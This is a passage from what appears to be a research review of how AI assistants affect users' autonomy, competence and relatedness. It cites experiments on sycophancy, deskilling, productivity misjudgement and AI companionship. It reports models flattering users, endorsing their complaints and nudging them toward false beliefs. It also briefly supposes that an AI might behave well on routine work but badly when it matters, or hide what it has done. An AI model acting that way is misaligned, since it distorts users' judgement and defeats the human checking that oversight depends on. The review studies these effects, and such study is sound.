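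### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, was the most common way Claude's conversations risked distorting beliefs. But transcripts can't show whether the agreement changed anyone's mind or whether people who had already made up their minds sought it out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, separated these possibilities by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant.

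Cheng and colleagues first checked how common the behaviour was. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers gave 11 models posts whose writers had lost the vote. In 51% of cases, on average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

Two preregistered experiments followed. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a single AI reply, which either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the averages were with the sycophantic assistant, on scales from 1 to 7.

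| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they had been | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted that assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Someone in the man's position would have become surer that the quarrel was his sister's fault and a little less inclined to apologise, and would have thought better of the assistant for it.

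The effect on repair was modest when people discussed their own conflicts, and it was based on what they said they would do, not on whether they actually apologised, which nobody checked. Both experiments compared one kind of assistant with another, so the difference could be due to flattery making people surer of themselves, disagreement making them less sure, or both.

The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why people became less willing to make amends. If so, an autonomy questionnaire would probably miss the cause, because a reply that leaves out the sister's point of view doesn't feel like pressure, and the man can hardly report an omission he didn't notice.

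*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds the comparisons missing from earlier work. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. One was a three-week trial in which people received a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Sycophantic advice felt good at the time but brought no lasting benefits, and dealing with other people came to feel like more effort.

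Thinking carefully may not be enough to protect people from false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who adjusts each belief exactly as far as the evidence warrants. Even this user can become confident of something false when talking to a chatbot biased towards agreeing with them.

Some made-up numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the man thinks there is a one in ten chance that his sister turned their brother against him, or odds of 1 to 9. He mentions the suspicion, and the assistant gives him a reason to believe it. If he thinks he is twice as likely to hear such a reason when the suspicion is true as when it is false, he should double the odds. After five such reasons the odds are 32 to 9, or about 78%. His arithmetic is right, but he is mistaken about how the assistant selects its reasons, and he won't discover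 that by thinking harder about his sister. The simulation shows that users can spiral like this without being careless, though it doesn't show how often real users do.

### When people do notice

People can report some losses of control when asked. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, two thirds of whom used one daily. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.22 for satisfaction but 3.33 for sense of control, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. The two scores were only moderately correlated (0.32). If people simply gave favourable answers about products they liked, the scores should have been closer. A company that asked only about satisfaction would have missed the lower sense of control.

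But the survey is weak evidence about how much control people had. It measured the sense of control with a single question, and most respondents were students. A score of 3.33 is above the midpoint, so the typical respondent didn't report being out of control. Control is also not the same as autonomy in SDT. Without a record of what the chatbots did, nobody can tell whether the people who felt less in control actually had less control.

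Several respondents wanted chatbots to remember corrections and stop repeating the same mistakes, which suggests they had noticed these failures. A chatbot that ignores a correction makes the user's lack of control obvious, much as the assistants that argued with Yang's participants did. About two thirds of the respondents said they double-checked information before acting on it, but they checked facts and numbers most often. The man can look up the date of his mother's operation but not whether he was unfair to his sister.

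Researchers should ask users about control, because people may be dissatisfied with it even when they like the product. But a good score is much weaker evidence than a complaint. A complaint usually means that the person has noticed a problem, while a good score could mean either that there was no problem or that the person didn't notice it.

### Endorsement based on a false belief

SDT's defenders can reply that autonomy requires people to stand behind what they do, not just to have a pleasant feeling of having chosen. Tyack and Mekler describe the theory as holding that people thrive when their actions reflect their truest values. On this view, the man who picked one of three openings about mediation was less autonomous than he thought, because he wouldn't have stood by his choice had he known why he was offered those three. His case would then show a flaw in the questionnaire but not in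 the theory.

Asking users again later works well for people who regretted their messages. Their explanation, "It wasn't me", is very nearly SDT's own description of an action that a person doesn't endorse. A questionnaire a week later might have caught a problem that one at the moment of sending could miss. Researchers can improve the test further by first telling people what the assistant did. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy, suggests that this would change some answers but not all. Some people lost motivation and doubted their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation, and some defended it with principles from psychotherapy.

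Reflection helps less when the person believes something false. Suppose the assistant has convinced the man that his sister spent their mother's savings, which she didn't. He cares about honesty, thinks it over for a month and writes a letter demanding an explanation. He agrees with every line of it. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone can act authentically on a badly distorted view of reality.

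There are reasons to count his endorsement anyway. Everyone acts on some false beliefs, so if every mistake cancelled autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. Researchers would also have to decide which users were right before they could say which were autonomous. SDT also predicts how people behave and feel when they act willingly, as the man does here. He may well put more effort into this letter than into one his wife forced him to write, as the theory predicts.

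But he wrongly thinks he is holding a thief to account, and he would want the letter back if he learned the truth. His mistake also differs from ordinary ignorance because the assistant caused it. Calvo and colleagues seem to have had such cases in mind when they required that nobody be deceiving the user. His endorsement is therefore good evidence about his motivation but poor evidence that he is in charge, so a study that measures users' motivation shouldn't report that they are in charge.

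Telling people the truth and asking them again would help only if they accepted the correction. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of giving them up, and a man who trusts his assistant more than he trusts a researcher may endorse the letter again. This approach also wouldn't work in many family quarrels, because nobody can establish the truth.

Random assignment can show that an assistant changed people's judgement even when nobody knows which judgement was right. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues didn't know who was at fault in any of the 800 conflicts. But chance decided who got which assistant, so people in the two groups should have been equally to blame on average. The groups still differed by about a point in how right they thought they had been, so at least one group's judgement was off, and the assistant had caused the difference.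 A study of autonomy could use the same design. If people randomly assigned to different assistants reach opposite decisions about similar problems, and both groups say the decision was entirely their own, their saying so doesn't show who was in charge.

### When independence is forced on people

A safe assistant need not make people do everything themselves. Designers of assistive technology for disabled people have long pursued independence, but disabled people do not always want to do things unaided. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of such technology and found that "autonomy" often meant doing things without help, while disabled people's own preferences were more varied. They cite research in which some wheelchair users found that using a device took more effort than it was worth and preferred to have a carer do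 the task.

Jang and colleagues warn that forcing people to be self-reliant can deeply frustrate their needs even when the technology appears to be working. They base this on the theory and published accounts, not on need scores. Suppose a man has a tremor that makes typing slow and painful. He knows what he wants to tell his sister and asks an assistant to write it down, but it makes him type the first paragraph himself. A researcher who counted the words he wrote unaided would record an improvement, but he might feel that the assistant was refusing to help and treating him like a child.

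Jang and colleagues would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" They use the term "relational sovereignty" for a person's recognised power to choose between doing something alone and doing it with others, and to set the terms. They define "dependence" as living with terms someone else imposed, which can happen even to a person alone with a machine. In this sense, a man who dictates a letter and can change any word of it is less dependent than one who types every word himself because the assistant won't take dictation.

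Researchers can partly answer the new question by having the man tell the assistant to take dictation, or to stop suggesting mediation, and checking whether it does. They don't need to ask how anyone feels to do this.

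## Whether feeling competent shows that a user is able

The man writing to his sister spends an evening on the letter with an AI assistant and ends up feeling that he can write a good letter. The assistant's comments may have taught him to write better, or the assistant may have written most of the good sentences itself. It may also have told him that a mediocre letter was moving. Because SDT defines competence as a feeling of being effective, he could get the same high competence score in all three cases.

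SDT uses the feeling of competence to explain motivation and wellbeing. The source of that feeling may matter less for this purpose, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether an assistant erodes people's skills or whether people could catch its mistakes.

### Separating skill from help and flattery

Suppose the man writes one letter with the assistant and one without it. Independent readers score both letters, and he guesses what score the assisted one got.

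| Why he feels capable | Letter with the assistant | His guess at its score | Letter without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has become a better writer | Good | About right | Better than he used to write |
| The assistant writes well | Good | About right | No better than before |
| The assistant flatters him | Mediocre | Too high | No better than before |

Real cases will be mixtures, and filling in the last column requires a sample of his writing from before he had the assistant. He should also guess the score of his unaided letter, which tests what psychologists call calibration, the match between people's estimates and their results. If he credits himself with work that the assistant mostly did, he can't plan around his reliance on it and may discover that reliance when he has to write something important alone.

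These scores still don't show whether he could check the assistant's work, since judging a letter and writing one are different skills. Measuring his ability to check it would require a separate test with planted errors.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known comparison of belief with performance comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it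 by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers had logged their own hours, so they knew how long they had worked, but never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

The evidence that they were slowed down is weaker than the evidence that they misjudged the effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method suited to so few people and gets a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect. A time saving of 20% is still far outside that range.

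People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which programmers finished a small standardised task 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. Both trials were about speed, and a programmer can judge his speed correctly while misjudging how well he understands the code.

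Newer models have probably turned the slowdown into a speedup. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten people who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers, though both ranges of uncertainty included a slowdown. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR (2026) also estimated, from transcripts of seven of its own staff in January 2026, that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with coding agents, and it treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

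It is unclear whether people still overestimate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see public work from only two, and it judged both claims exaggerated. The 2025 trial was the only field experiment METR knew of that had compared people's estimates with their own measured times. Repeating it is getting harder because fewer people agree to work without AI.

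### Guessing one's own score

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used AI on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They scored about 3 points above a baseline from test norms, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI this pattern weakened or disappeared. The paper attributes this to AI making output an unreliable guide to ability, whereas a novice's essay used to read like the work of a novice.

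People overrate themselves without AI as well, so the LSAT result doesn't show that AI caused the error. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) is evidence against AI generally making people overrate themselves. In that study, 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test. Every group *under*estimated its score, by 0.93 questions on average without AI and by 0.53 with an ordinary AI assistant, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Participants in the two studies were judging different things, which may explain some of the conflict. Those in the LSAT study were rating answers that AI had helped to produce, so they had to work out how good the joint result was.

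People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

### After the assistant is gone

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with an assistant from the change in what they can do alone. That change is K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is a person's unaided ability at the start and K₁ is the same ability after a period of use. Assisted work can improve a lot while this difference stays at zero or turns negative.

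Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the better controlled of their two experiments, they analysed 585 people, who first solved three easy problems alone. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so users could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more without it. The AI group solved 71% of these and the control group 77%. An earlier version of the experiment found a much wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding people had probably left more weak participants in the AI group.

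The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so something else about them may explain the difference, although the groups had done equally well on the opening problems. Fifteen minutes is also too short for anyone to lose a skill. The people who asked for answers had practised less, and some may have resented losing the help.

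Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, come closer to a real working situation, and they also asked people how much they had learned. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and was not reliably faster. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap than those points imply.)

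Both groups enjoyed the tasks about equally, and the AI group found them easier. All 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. If Shen and Tamkin had asked people then how competent they felt, the AI group might well have scored higher. But when they asked how much people had learned, the group without AI reported learning more, and it had. So self-reports can match the real difference between groups if the question is about learning. This was an exploratory result from a small sample, and a difference between group averages doesn't mean that any one person could judge how much they had missed.

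Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The four who repeatedly had it fix or check their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. With groups this small, these figures are only suggestive.

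Other trials have found gains. In one that Fan reviews, Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 students an assistant, which raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised expressing empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. That assistant would probably be good for the man and his letter, since it left the writing to the person. Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of the same model with about a thousand school pupils. The ordinary version improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints improved practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores.

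Fan concludes that the evidence can't yet show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The models in these trials are also old. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a greater loss than the chat assistant they tested, because people using an agent don't have to work out what to ask. This prediction is plausible, but an agent that explained its work well might do better than GPT-4o.

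### When users notice a loss

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project, using three surveys and four focus groups. Some students called their work empty, and others said that it didn't feel like theirs or that they hadn't learned much. They had good reason to notice these problems, because many had got stuck in code they couldn't follow and had to ask the AI to fix its own mistakes.

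The students were less aware of which decisions they had handed over to AI. They repeatedly denied letting it choose the architecture, the overall structure of their software. But one had asked it which files a working back end needed and what to put in them, which settles much of the architecture. When the moderator asked what they did with answers they couldn't check, one student said "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded.

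The researchers found the problem in the focus groups and in answers that students wrote in their own words, but not in responses to the surveys' fixed questions. They didn't try to count how many students were affected. Some students thought the project was pointless anyway, so AI wasn't the only cause. Several others kept control throughout. One used AI only for tasks they already knew how to do, and caught its mistakes.

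*Always Want to Use it for Everything* found a similar mismatch. Its 290 participants were Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots nevertheless disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The scales borrow heavily from addiction research and include items on experiences such as being unable to bear losing access. The participants described more ordinary experiences. One felt their coding skills weaken as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Another wondered whether they had fewer skills than they thought and "just have false security from my chatbot usage". *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports similar doubts among junior programmers, most of whom thought that they learned less deeply with AI.

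Nobody tested the young adults' abilities, so the survey shows only that they feel a loss of ability. People can also feel less able than they are. One participant felt almost helpless without a chatbot while knowing, "logically", that they could learn new things without it. An assistant may frustrate someone's need for competence but leave their skills intact. That would still be a harm, though a test score alone would not reveal it, and the remedy would be reassurance or practice.

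### Optimal challenge

SDT may answer the worry about false competence. According to the theory, people feel most competent when a task is an optimal challenge, hard enough to stretch them but within their reach. If so, an assistant that does everything should leave its users feeling little competence, because it leaves them no challenge. This fits well with the students who found their work empty. A false sense of competence would then be harder to produce than the letter example suggests.

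A direct test did not support the claim. In *Objective Difficulty-Skill Balance Impacts Perceived Balance but Not Behaviour*, Deterding and Cutting (2023) varied how well a game's difficulty matched its players' skill. A closer match made the game seem better balanced but didn't change what players did, although the theory predicts it should. One null result from one game doesn't refute the claim, but researchers can't safely assume that users will turn away from an overhelpful assistant because they feel the lack of challenge.

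Claims about competence are also hard to test when the word covers several things. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an effect, using a skill, performing well and becoming more capable. It matches each with existing mathematical models from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. If an assistant writes the man's letter, he could have an effect on his sister and perform well without using a skill or becoming more capable. A single competence score would combine all four.

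There is better evidence that difficulty helps people *learn*. Fan draws on a long line of research on "desirable difficulties", in which people who have to recall things and correct their own errors find practice harder but remember more. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers without AI met more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably why they did better on the quiz. But too much difficulty doesn't help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high when AI feedback told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. So optimal challenge doesn't resolve the dilemma that Kirk and colleagues describe between present and future competence, because the same level of help may not serve both.

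### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill may be harmless if the tool is reliable. Few people mind being slow at long division, because a calculator is always at hand and practically never wrong. Similarly, the man with the letter may not need to be good at writing to his sister if he does it once in ten years. Unaided tests can also miss what people gain, because they don't measure what someone can now build only with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 programmers at Microsoft about what AI let them do, and 36.9% described work they couldn't do before.

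The reply fails when people have to do without the assistant, and above all when they have to check its work. The Microsoft study concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own output, which leaves the judging to the programmer. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the group that had used AI fell furthest behind the other group in debugging, which involves noticing that code is wrong and working out why. People who use AI are also the most likely to need that skill, because they have to supervise its work.

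A better assistant doesn't automatically solve this problem. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error and the user catches 80% of them, so two bad drafts in a hundred get through. A newer assistant makes a serious error in only one draft in fifty, but the user has stopped reading carefully and catches only 20%, so 1.6 in a hundred get through. The assistant makes a fifth as many serious errors, but the finished drafts are barely better. Someone who judged the user's ability by those drafts would conclude that it had improved slightly, even though the user now misses 80% of serious errors, up from 20%.

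A calculator's past reliability is a good guide to its next answer, but an AI system's is a poor guide if the system might behave well on routine work and badly when it matters, or hide what it has done. In that case, a person needs to check the work to catch failures that the track record doesn't reveal, and a user who can no longer tell good work from bad can't do that, even if they appear to be checking.

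Experienced people may be able to stop doing a task themselves and still judge the AI's work, at least for a time. The student who caught the AI's mistakes already knew how to do the tasks. People who learn a job with an assistant from the start may never learn how, so researchers should test them separately. Both groups should be given drafts with planted errors, after each person is asked how many errors they expect to find. Someone who expects to miss half can ask for a second reader, but someone who wrongly expects to catch nearly all of them will probably send the draft without one.

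## Whether an AI assistant can satisfy the need for relatedness

Researchers can check whether someone is as capable as he feels by having him work without the assistant. A feeling of relatedness is harder to check because it also concerns someone else. Suppose the man who wants to write to his sister has talked to an assistant most evenings for a year. He says that it understands him and that he feels less alone. But SDT holds that people need to care for others as well as receive care, so a year of being listened to may not have met his need for relatedness.

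### Mutual support and conditional affection

According to relationships motivation theory, SDT's account of close relationships, people can feel used or misunderstood even in warm company, because relatedness comes from being valued for their own sake by someone who also respects their autonomy.

La Guardia and colleagues (2000) asked young adults how secure they felt with several of the people closest to them. Lasting differences between people accounted for only about a third of the variation in their answers. The rest was variation across each person's relationships, and people felt more secure with those who better satisfied their needs. Satisfaction of the need for autonomy was linked to security even after the researchers controlled for relatedness. So a man might be guarded with his sister and at ease with his brother because his brother lets him make up his own mind.

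The support also has to go both ways. Deci, La Guardia and colleagues studied pairs of best friends in *On the benefits of giving as well as receiving autonomy support* (2006). People who received more support for their autonomy reported more need satisfaction and a better friendship, and so did people who gave more. When the researchers analyzed giving and receiving together, giving had the stronger link with wellbeing. This was a correlation, so it may be that being happier leads people to give more support.

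Conditional regard makes the needs for autonomy and relatedness conflict instead of supporting each other. A parent who uses it shows a child extra affection for doing what the parent wants and withdraws affection otherwise, so the child has to choose between closeness and a will of their own. Assor and colleagues (2004) found that college students who described their parents this way tended to behave as their parents had wanted, but felt they had little choice. They were briefly pleased when they succeeded, but felt guilt and shame for longer when they failed. They also felt more rejected by their parents and resented them more.

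The other person's motives matter too. People lose trust and interest in someone who they think is spending time with them for an outside reward. Weinstein and Ryan (2010) found that even useful help does little for the recipient unless the helper gave it willingly.

### What a system without needs could offer

The table applies these ideas to the man's assistant.

| What a good relationship provides | What the assistant could do | Why that might fall short |
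|---|---|---|
| Support for his autonomy | Ask what he wants to tell his sister, and accept it if he decides not to write | It may be steering him without his noticing |
| Support for his competence | Point out what works in his draft | The praise may be flattery |
| Affection without conditions | Stay warm whatever he decides | It would be just as warm to anyone |
| Help given willingly | Say that it is glad to help | It would say so whether or not it could be glad |
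| Somebody to care for | Ask for his help and thank him | If it has no needs, he can't meet them |

An assistant can do the first three things well, sometimes better than a tired brother, and it doesn't sulk when the user ignores its advice. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviewed 30. Users liked the chatbots partly because they were always available and endlessly tolerant, which no friend can be.

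An AI assistant's endless tolerance may mean less than a person's because the assistant gives up nothing to provide it. The company behind the assistant can also set conditions, such as a subscription, or withdraw the product. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back.

The last two rows of the table differ from the others because they depend on whether the system has a will or any needs, which better conversation wouldn't change.

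### Real reciprocity or the experience of care

One answer is that only real reciprocity counts. If someone secretly paid the man's best friend to like him, the man would be wrong to think he had a friend, even if he never found out. Similarly, if he asks how the assistant is feeling and it has no feelings, he hasn't been kind to anybody. The study of best friends suggests that this may also matter for well-being. If giving support is good for people because it helps somebody, they miss that benefit with a companion that has no needs.

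The other answer is that the experience of being cared for is enough. SDT treats need satisfaction as an experience, and its predictions depend on what an event means to the person. SDT researchers have relied on this in the laboratory. Niemiec and Deci had people exchange personal disclosures with an accomplice posing as another participant. Even though the partner was acting, people enjoyed the interaction more when the researchers supported their autonomy and less when the researchers paid them to take part. Zhu and colleagues found that people also felt better after helping an AI agent with an app that didn't exist, at least when it supported their autonomy or competence.

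Niemiec and Deci's participants thought they had met a sincere person, whereas the man knows he is talking to software. This difference may matter less than it seems if people can feel cared for without believing that anyone cares about them. Many of the heavy users Manoli and colleagues studied were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a combination the researchers call "bounded personhood".

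Some of this disagreement is about what to call a relationship, but the two answers also lead to different predictions. If feeling close is enough, people who feel close to an assistant and see few people should do as well over the years as people with friends. If reciprocity is necessary, they should do worse, however high their relatedness scores are.

### Questionnaires reworded for AI

In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) developed a questionnaire for people who use text-based AI socially. The first sample was 467 adults in Britain and the United States, who pasted in two of their conversations to show that they had a companion. About three quarters named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and most of the rest named a dedicated companion app. The questionnaire gives one score for a purposeful, fulfilling exchange and another for bonding, which includes items on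 mutual care and on being in each other's presence.

Banks also adapted the relatedness items from the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale to see how companionship relates to wellbeing. The original items are about the people in someone's life, while the adapted ones are about how interacting with the AI has affected feelings such as "how close and connected you feel with others".

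"Others" could mean only other people, or it could include the AI. If the assistant helps the man write to his sister and they start talking again, he could truthfully say that it has made him feel closer to others. Another man who has stopped calling his family and feels close only to the assistant might give the same answer. A researcher worried about isolation couldn't use this item to tell the two men apart.

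Banks found that people with stronger AI companionship reported more relatedness and no more loneliness. If AI companions displaced human relationships, Banks reasoned, these people should have reported less relatedness and more loneliness. Two companionship scores, bonding and fulfilling exchange, together accounted for 32% of the variation in relatedness and less than 2% of the variation in loneliness. Only bonding was linked to relatedness, while fulfilling exchange had a small link to lower loneliness. In a second sample of 249 people, both scores were linked to relatedness, and the link between fulfilling exchange and lower loneliness disappeared.

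The strong link with relatedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two questionnaires overlap. Someone who agrees that their connection with an AI involves mutual care has nearly answered the relatedness questions already. A single survey also can't detect displacement, because displacement is a change over time.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for groups with similar answers among the same 467 people and found five. They used the two companionship scores and three other measures: how much practical usefulness motivated people, how much they felt the AI was part of themselves, and to what extent they thought it could feel things. The table gives each group's average scores on scales from 1 to 7, ordered from the least attached group to the most.

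| Group | Share of people | Belief that the AI can feel | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Even the most attached group was, on average, undecided about whether the AI could feel. This fits the idea of bounded personhood and counts against the view that people must be fooled into thinking a machine has feelings before they can bond with it. The most attached people also cared most about the AI's practical usefulness, so researchers studying ordinary work assistants can't assume that questions about relatedness apply only to companion apps.

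After adjusting for weekly hours of use, Sahandi and Banks found that group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. They conclude that AI can meet immediate relational needs but may not resolve people's wider disconnection from others.

That's a plausible reading, but the data fit several others. The most attached group was the least lonely, which could mean that the AI relieved their loneliness or that people with full lives find it easier to enjoy an AI. The group had only about 30 people, and it was reliably less lonely than just two of the other four groups. Sahandi and Banks also point out that the loneliness questions didn't distinguish between feeling cut off from people and feeling cut off from the AI. One of the three questions was about lacking companionship, and a man who spends every evening with a chatbot and sees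 nobody might sincerely say that he doesn't lack it.

### The same tutor under two labels

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* reports an experiment that separates what a tutor says from what students believe the tutor is. Twenty-seven students from introductory programming courses each had two text chats of about half an hour, one with a tutor labeled "human" and one with a tutor labeled "AI". The same researcher wrote both tutors' messages and, from the eleventh student on, did not know which label the student had seen.

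The researchers adapted the relatedness questions from a scale about university courses, replacing "instructor" with "tutor" and removing the items about other students. They also dropped an item about not being close to the instructors, because half an hour is too short to get close to a tutor. The four remaining items were about whether the student liked the tutor, got along with the tutor, felt that the tutor cared about them, and felt that the tutor disliked them.

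The median relatedness score was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI". Because the researchers compared four outcomes, they required a p-value below 0.0125 to limit false positives. The p-value for this difference was 0.038, so it is suggestive but could be due to chance. The median competence score was the same under both labels. The researchers didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students remarked that the "human" sounded like an AI, which may have shrunk the difference in relatedness.

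The interviews make the result on relatedness more believable. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. One asked why the "AI" had typed "haha" when it wasn't laughing. Another opened the "human" session with "o captain my captain" and was annoyed when the tutor stuck to the script instead of playing along. The student said this was less frustrating when they imagined the tutor was an AI. But five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human", and one said they could make many mistakes with an AI without it judging them. For students like these, an AI may come closer to offering unconditional affection, if only because they don't fear its disapproval.

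"The tutor cares about me" measures a belief about the tutor, while Banks's question measures the user's own feelings. A student who found the AI encouraging but thinks software can't care about anyone should disagree with the tutoring item, but can still score highly on Banks's. Using the tutoring item in effect assumes that reciprocity matters, and using Banks's assumes that the experience is enough, so a researcher who picks either scale takes a position on whether relatedness needs reciprocity, even without noticing.

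### Feeling understood, and being agreed with

In *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026), Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva varied the behaviour but kept the label the same. They drew on research on human intimacy, which finds that people grow close when one of them reveals something personal and the other responds with understanding, validation and care, which psychologists call perceived responsiveness.

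*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments. In one, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was warm, factual or left on its default settings. The warm version made people feel closer to it and gave them a greater sense of belonging and of meaningful existence. The default version did about as well as the factual one. In the other experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or deep personal ones. Its tone mattered more than its questions. The deeper questions helped only indirectly, by getting people to reveal more, which gave the chatbot more to respond to.

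Belonging is close to relatedness, though neither it nor meaningful existence is one of SDT's three needs. The experiments show that a few instructions to a model can make people feel connected within minutes, even when they know they are talking to a machine. A company could use similar instructions to raise its relatedness scores, and the scores wouldn't show whether its users' lives had improved.

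Warmth can also come with agreement, though the two are different. If the man complains about his sister, an assistant might soothe him by saying that it makes sense to be hurt, reframe the situation by asking whether she could have thought he didn't want her help, or endorse his complaint by saying that she was selfish to leave their mother's care to him. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three kinds of response in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, by default, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two other AI models rated the replies.

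Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The friend's extra endorsement was mostly calm agreement with how the writer explained events and judged other people, so it was not noticeable from the tone. The difference between friend and therapist was larger when people were venting.

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 members of the public to judge a sample of the replies. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the lay raters judging a reply noticed the endorsement in only 18 of 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. A company that chose between the two personas by asking which was more helpful would have no reason to prefer the one that endorsed less.

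The size of this blind spot is uncertain. There were only thirty instances, and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. Lay raters weren't much better at spotting reframing, catching 67% of it. They were also reading replies to strangers, and might be more or less alert when reading a reply about their own family. Endorsement also isn't always wrong, since some people have good reason to complain about their families.

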